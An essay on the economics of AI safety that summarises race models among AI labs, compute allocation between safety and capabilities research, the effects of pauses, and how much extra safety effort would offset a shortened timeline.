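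On Tallinn's figures, a company that spends $60 million on safety and $940 million on capabilities easily passes this test, because it would raise safety spending by at least 6 per cent and capabilities spending by about 0.1 per cent. But if other developers also spend 6 per cent of their research budgets on safety, the company leaves the ratio of safety to capabilities spending unchanged. The comparison with other developers is probably fairer, because much of the $1 trillion presumably pays for chips that serve customers. Neither comparison allows for rivals speeding up in response.

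### Races between developers

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race among n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to the other teams, where e is the enmity between them. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

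Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth se to it on average. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case the cut makes a disaster more likely by ε. The gain and the loss balance when

s = μ/(en),

so the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. If μ and e are both 1, the probability is 50 per cent with two teams and 80 per cent with five. Halving the enmity lowers these figures to zero and 60 per cent.

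Information about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. If each of the two teams in the example knows only its own capability, the probability of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent, because a team that knows it is weak takes more risks. The probability is also 67 per cent if both teams know both capabilities, because a leader with a close rival cannot be very cautious without risking its lead.

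A small extension of the model covers research that reduces how much safety slows a team down. If a unit of safety lowers a team's score by only 0.8 units, then with two teams the chosen level of safety rises from 0.5 to 0.625, and the probability of disaster falls from 50 to 37.5 per cent. The teams give up as much speed as before but get more safety in return.

This result depends on the teams having few choices. The model does not include calendar time, and a team can go faster only by giving up safety. Real developers can also respond to better safety techniques by putting more compute into capabilities.

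Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, includes that response. Three labs compete during a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab puts 5 per cent of its compute into safety and divides the rest between capabilities research and customers. Slowing down reduces the cumulative hazard, which is the monthly risk of catastrophe added up over the period, but gives rivals a better chance at a commercial prize. With N labs, each accepts another month of delay only if the delay lowers the cumulative hazard by at least

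Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Here r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how strongly an earlier arrival improves a lab's odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the total value at stake. With Gan's numbers, this comes to 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 per cent a month. Labs under a common rule would accept a month of delay for a reduction of only 0.25 per cent, because none of them would lose the lead by delaying and they would take the whole hazard into account. The competing labs finish in 18 months with a 75 per cent probability of catastrophe, while labs under the common rule take 69 months with a 6 per cent probability.

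In Gan's model, labs speed up capabilities research when safety research improves. If safety research became 25 per cent more productive and the labs did not respond, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 per cent. But the labs raise the share of compute they spend on capabilities research from 50 to 61 per cent, so the probability falls only to 66 per cent. Across the improvements that Gan tests, the labs' response cancels 26 to 34 per cent of the gain. It would have to be roughly three to four times as large to cancel the whole gain.

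The labs also race faster when safety research is much less productive, because delay then gives them little protection. At three quarters of the original productivity, they put all available compute into capabilities research.

In the model, if one lab alone adopts the pace of the common rule, its rivals lower their research share only from 50 to 35 per cent, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent. The labs would all slow to the coordinated pace if they published every capabilities finding immediately, because none could get ahead. Real publication comes with delays and also reaches foreign rivals, so this argument about incentives is not a case for publishing everything.

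These figures depend heavily on Gan's inputs. The 75 per cent probability at full speed comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan sets κ so that competing labs choose to put half their compute into research. If that probability is 25 per cent instead, a common rule lowers it by 21 percentage points rather than 69.

Some evidence suggests that competition affects people the way such models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind in a simplified race were more likely to choose unsafe development. They also responded to their opponent's most recent move. However, they were playing a game, so the experiment provides little evidence about how strongly companies would react.

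### How much to spend on safety

Growth economists treat safety as something people buy by giving up consumption. In a 2025 paper, Charles Jones applied this approach to the question of how much to spend on reducing existential risk from AI. Gan notes that Jones ends the paper by asking whether a tax on AI chips should fund safety research.

The basic comparison in such models is simple. Spending is worthwhile if

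L × ΔP > cost,

where L is the loss from a catastrophe and ΔP is how much the spending lowers its probability. Suppose, for illustration, that people value avoiding a catastrophe at ten years of income. Spending 1 per cent of a year's income on safety is then worthwhile if it lowers the probability by more than 0.1 percentage points. The hard part is estimating ΔP, which could even be negative if the money also speeds up capabilities.

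Gan asks instead where a lab should find more compute for safety. The lab starts with 50 per cent of its compute in capabilities research, 5 per cent in safety and 45 per cent serving customers. If safety's share is s, researchers build up safety knowledge at a rate proportional to

0.5 + 0.5 × √(s/0.05).

When safety gets 5 per cent of compute, half of the learning does not depend on that compute, and the rest has diminishing returns. Raising safety's share to 20 per cent therefore makes learning only 1.5 times as fast. Gan assumes these returns rather than estimating them.

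A regulator in the model tries to minimise the probability of catastrophe without reducing service to customers by more than a fixed amount. If that amount is 11.5 per cent of the service they would have received during the takeoff period, moving compute from customers to safety, mostly early on, lowers the probability from 75 to 51 per cent. Letting the regulator cut capabilities research as well lowers it by less than one further percentage point. But if research already uses more than about 64 per cent of compute, slowing it achieves the same reduction in risk with less lost service. Anthropic's share-sale filing implies that at least 73 per cent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. Research may still have had less than 64 per cent, because the 73 per cent includes free users and internal use.

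Spillovers matter a great deal to this regulator. When safety work also advances capabilities, better models arrive sooner and customers lose less, so the regulator can require more safety work. A regulator who must choose a fixed rule without knowing whether there is a spillover may end up with a probability of catastrophe 5.9 percentage points higher than necessary. Learning whether there is a spillover would remove this loss, but learning whether safety research is unproductive would not reduce it. The model does not include a rival that uses the same spillover to go faster.

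### AI that speeds up research

Forecasters disagree about how much faster research labour must become to double the pace of AI progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that it must become about 5 times as fast. It puts the figure implied by the AI Futures Project's model at about 8, and takes a statement by Anthropic to imply about 40. If the pace of progress is proportional to labour speed raised to a fixed power, the three figures correspond to powers of about 0.43, 0.33 and 0.19.

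*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI. The estimate covers progress in capabilities, and safety research may have sped up by a different amount.

Gan's takeoff model covers both. The pace of capabilities depends on compute and on how good current AI is at research:

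pace = φ(F) × (research compute)^0.5.

F is the level of capability, which rises from 0 to 1 over the takeoff period, and φ(F) is the research productivity of AI at that level, which rises tenfold. Compute doubles every six months. At full speed, capability takes about 15 months to rise from 0 to 0.5 and 3 months to rise from 0.5 to 1. Three quarters of the danger falls in those last 3 months.

In one mathematical model, safety knowledge, S, multiplies the danger of every later AI system by e^(−S). At the usual share of compute, each month of safety research removes 8.3 per cent of the remaining danger. A 12-month pause at the start, with the research compute moved to safety, lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 15 per cent.

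In the main version, however, better AI does not make safety research more productive. By the end, AI has made capabilities research ten times as fast for the same compute, so the speed-up of safety research relative to capabilities research is only 0.1. In another version, safety research becomes three times as productive, which raises this ratio to 0.3. Gan fits the productivity of safety research to the AI Futures Project's judgement that strict regulation could lower the probability of catastrophe to 40 per cent. The model is therefore useful for comparing policies, but it can't show whether safety research will be productive enough.

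### Half the time with each generation

*Against racing to AGI* argues that a race that doubled the pace of AI would halve the time safety researchers have with each generation, so they would have made less progress by the time AI reached any later level. The paper also gives the main counterargument, which is that safety researchers need advanced models, both as objects of study and as tools that do some of the research, so slowing AI may slow them too. If AI speeds up their work enough, getting better models sooner might seem to make up for the lost time.

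Suppose that three generations of AI last a year each, and that safety researchers do 100 units of work with the first, 200 with the second and 400 with the third, for a total of 700 before a dangerous fourth generation arrives. If development is twice as fast, each generation lasts six months and the researchers do 50, 100 and 200 units, for a total of 350. Making the third generation far more helpful would raise both totals, but researchers would still do half as much work with each generation at the faster pace.

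By a fixed date, though, faster development produces more safety work. After a year and a half, researchers have done 350 units at the faster pace and 200 at the slower one. This difference matters if a careless rival will build dangerous AI in a year and a half whatever anyone else does. If the danger comes from the developer's own next generation, the halving argument is right.

The argument assumes that whatever doubles the pace of AI does not change the yearly rate of safety work in each generation. That may be too pessimistic if the pace doubles because of a larger supply of AI labour, which safety researchers can also use. But under Gan's assumptions about diminishing returns, a lab that used compute alone to double safety researchers' yearly output, and so break even, would have to raise safety's share of compute from 5 to 45 per cent.

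Racing could also make some safety work less useful. *Against racing to AGI* points out that tests for dangerous capabilities and audits of a model's goals are worth much less if a developer can't stop when these checks find a problem. If half of the 350 units went into such work and racing made it worthless, 175 useful units would remain.

### The break-even rise in safety work

Paul Christiano's highest estimate of how much ChatGPT shortened the time to dangerous AI was 4 weeks, and Oliver Habryka's was 16. If dangerous AI would otherwise have taken ten years, these are reductions of 0.8 and 3.1 per cent. By the break-even formula, a > b/(1 − b), safety effort would have to rise by about 0.8 or 3.2 per cent to compensate, which is 4 or 16 more researchers in a field of 500.

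This seems achievable, but the increase has to last for the whole decade. If the publicity raised safety effort for only two years, it would have to rise by about 15 per cent in those years to make up for 16 weeks. The required increase also depends on how much time was left and what kind of work has to be done:

| Assumption | Rise needed for 4 lost weeks | Rise needed for 16 lost weeks |
|---|---|---|
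| Ten years left, and labour can replace time | 0.8% | 3.2% |
| Two years left instead of ten | 4.0% | 18.1% |
| Ten years left, but extra labour is half as effective | 1.6% | 6.4% |
| Ten years left, and the lost weeks fall in a final year that is ten times as productive | 4.2% | 19.2% |

The third row, for work that partly depends on calendar time, assumes that 1 per cent more labour produces only about half a per cent more useful work. If extra labour made no difference, no increase in effort could make up for even one lost week.

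New competitors could shorten the takeoff period much more than a single product could. In Gan's race model, adding a third lab to two others shortens it from 27.7 to 18 months, so safety effort would have to rise by 54 per cent to make up for the lost time. A fourth lab shortens it to 14.6 months, which requires a further 23 per cent. These increases are too high for a small entrant, because every new lab in the model has as much compute as the existing ones.

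The last row of the table shows the effect of losing time when AI labour is most useful. If safety researchers do 100 units of work a year for nine years and 1,000 in the tenth, they do 1,900 in total. Losing 16 weeks of the tenth year removes 307 units, but losing 16 weeks of the first removes only 31, which a 1.6 per cent rise in effort would make up. If ChatGPT only shortened the time researchers had with early models, its effect was closer to the first-year loss.

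In Gan's takeoff model, however, an extra month of safety research is most valuable at the start, because what researchers learn then makes every later model safer. At the usual level of safety research, pausing after about month 16 of 18 does more harm than good, because the current model is already dangerous and little of the danger is still to come.

Even if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end, a year-long pause still works best at the start. Waiting helps noticeably only if researchers also lose half of what they have learned as models change. The best pause then begins in month 9.2 and lowers the probability of catastrophe by 47.9 percentage points, compared with 44.8 for a pause at the start.

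Gan's takeoff period would still start late in a ten-year calculation, since AI can already automate machine learning engineering by then. Losing a week may therefore do the most harm when AI can do much of the safety research but is not yet very dangerous.
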